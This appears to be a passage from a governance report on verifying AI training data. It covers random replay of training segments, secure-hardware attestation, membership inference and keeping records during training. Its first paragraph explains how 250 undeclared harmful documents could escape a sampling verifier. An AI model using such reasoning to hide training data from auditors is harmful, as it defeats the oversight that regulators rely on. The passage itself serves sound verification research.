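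That protocol can also miss small additions of harmful data. Suppose a developer leaves 250 planted documents off its declared list, and each one falls in a different stretch of training. A verifier who repeats a random 1% of the stretches has roughly a 92% chance (1 − 0.99^250) of repeating at least one that contained a planted document. But one document among thousands changes the parameters very little, and the verifier has to tolerate small differences because of randomness in training, so they could easily miss its effect.

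Secure hardware could provide a different kind of proof. A chip with a protected area could sign a statement that it ran a particular program on data with a given hash, without revealing the data. Reuel and colleagues note that existing chips lack the necessary firmware, and that the extra computation could make this impractical for the largest training runs.

Proving that a developer did not use particular data is even harder, and a regulator worried about hazardous text would want this proof most. The verifier would need a complete account of the training data, including the data for any earlier model the developer started from, and would have to search all of it. Membership inference could provide some evidence about a particular document, but a negative result would be only weak evidence that the document was not used.

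Developers could make later proofs easier by saving hashes, transcripts and copies of the parameters during training, even though the methods for checking them are not ready. If they don't, nobody will be able to create a trustworthy record of the run afterwards.
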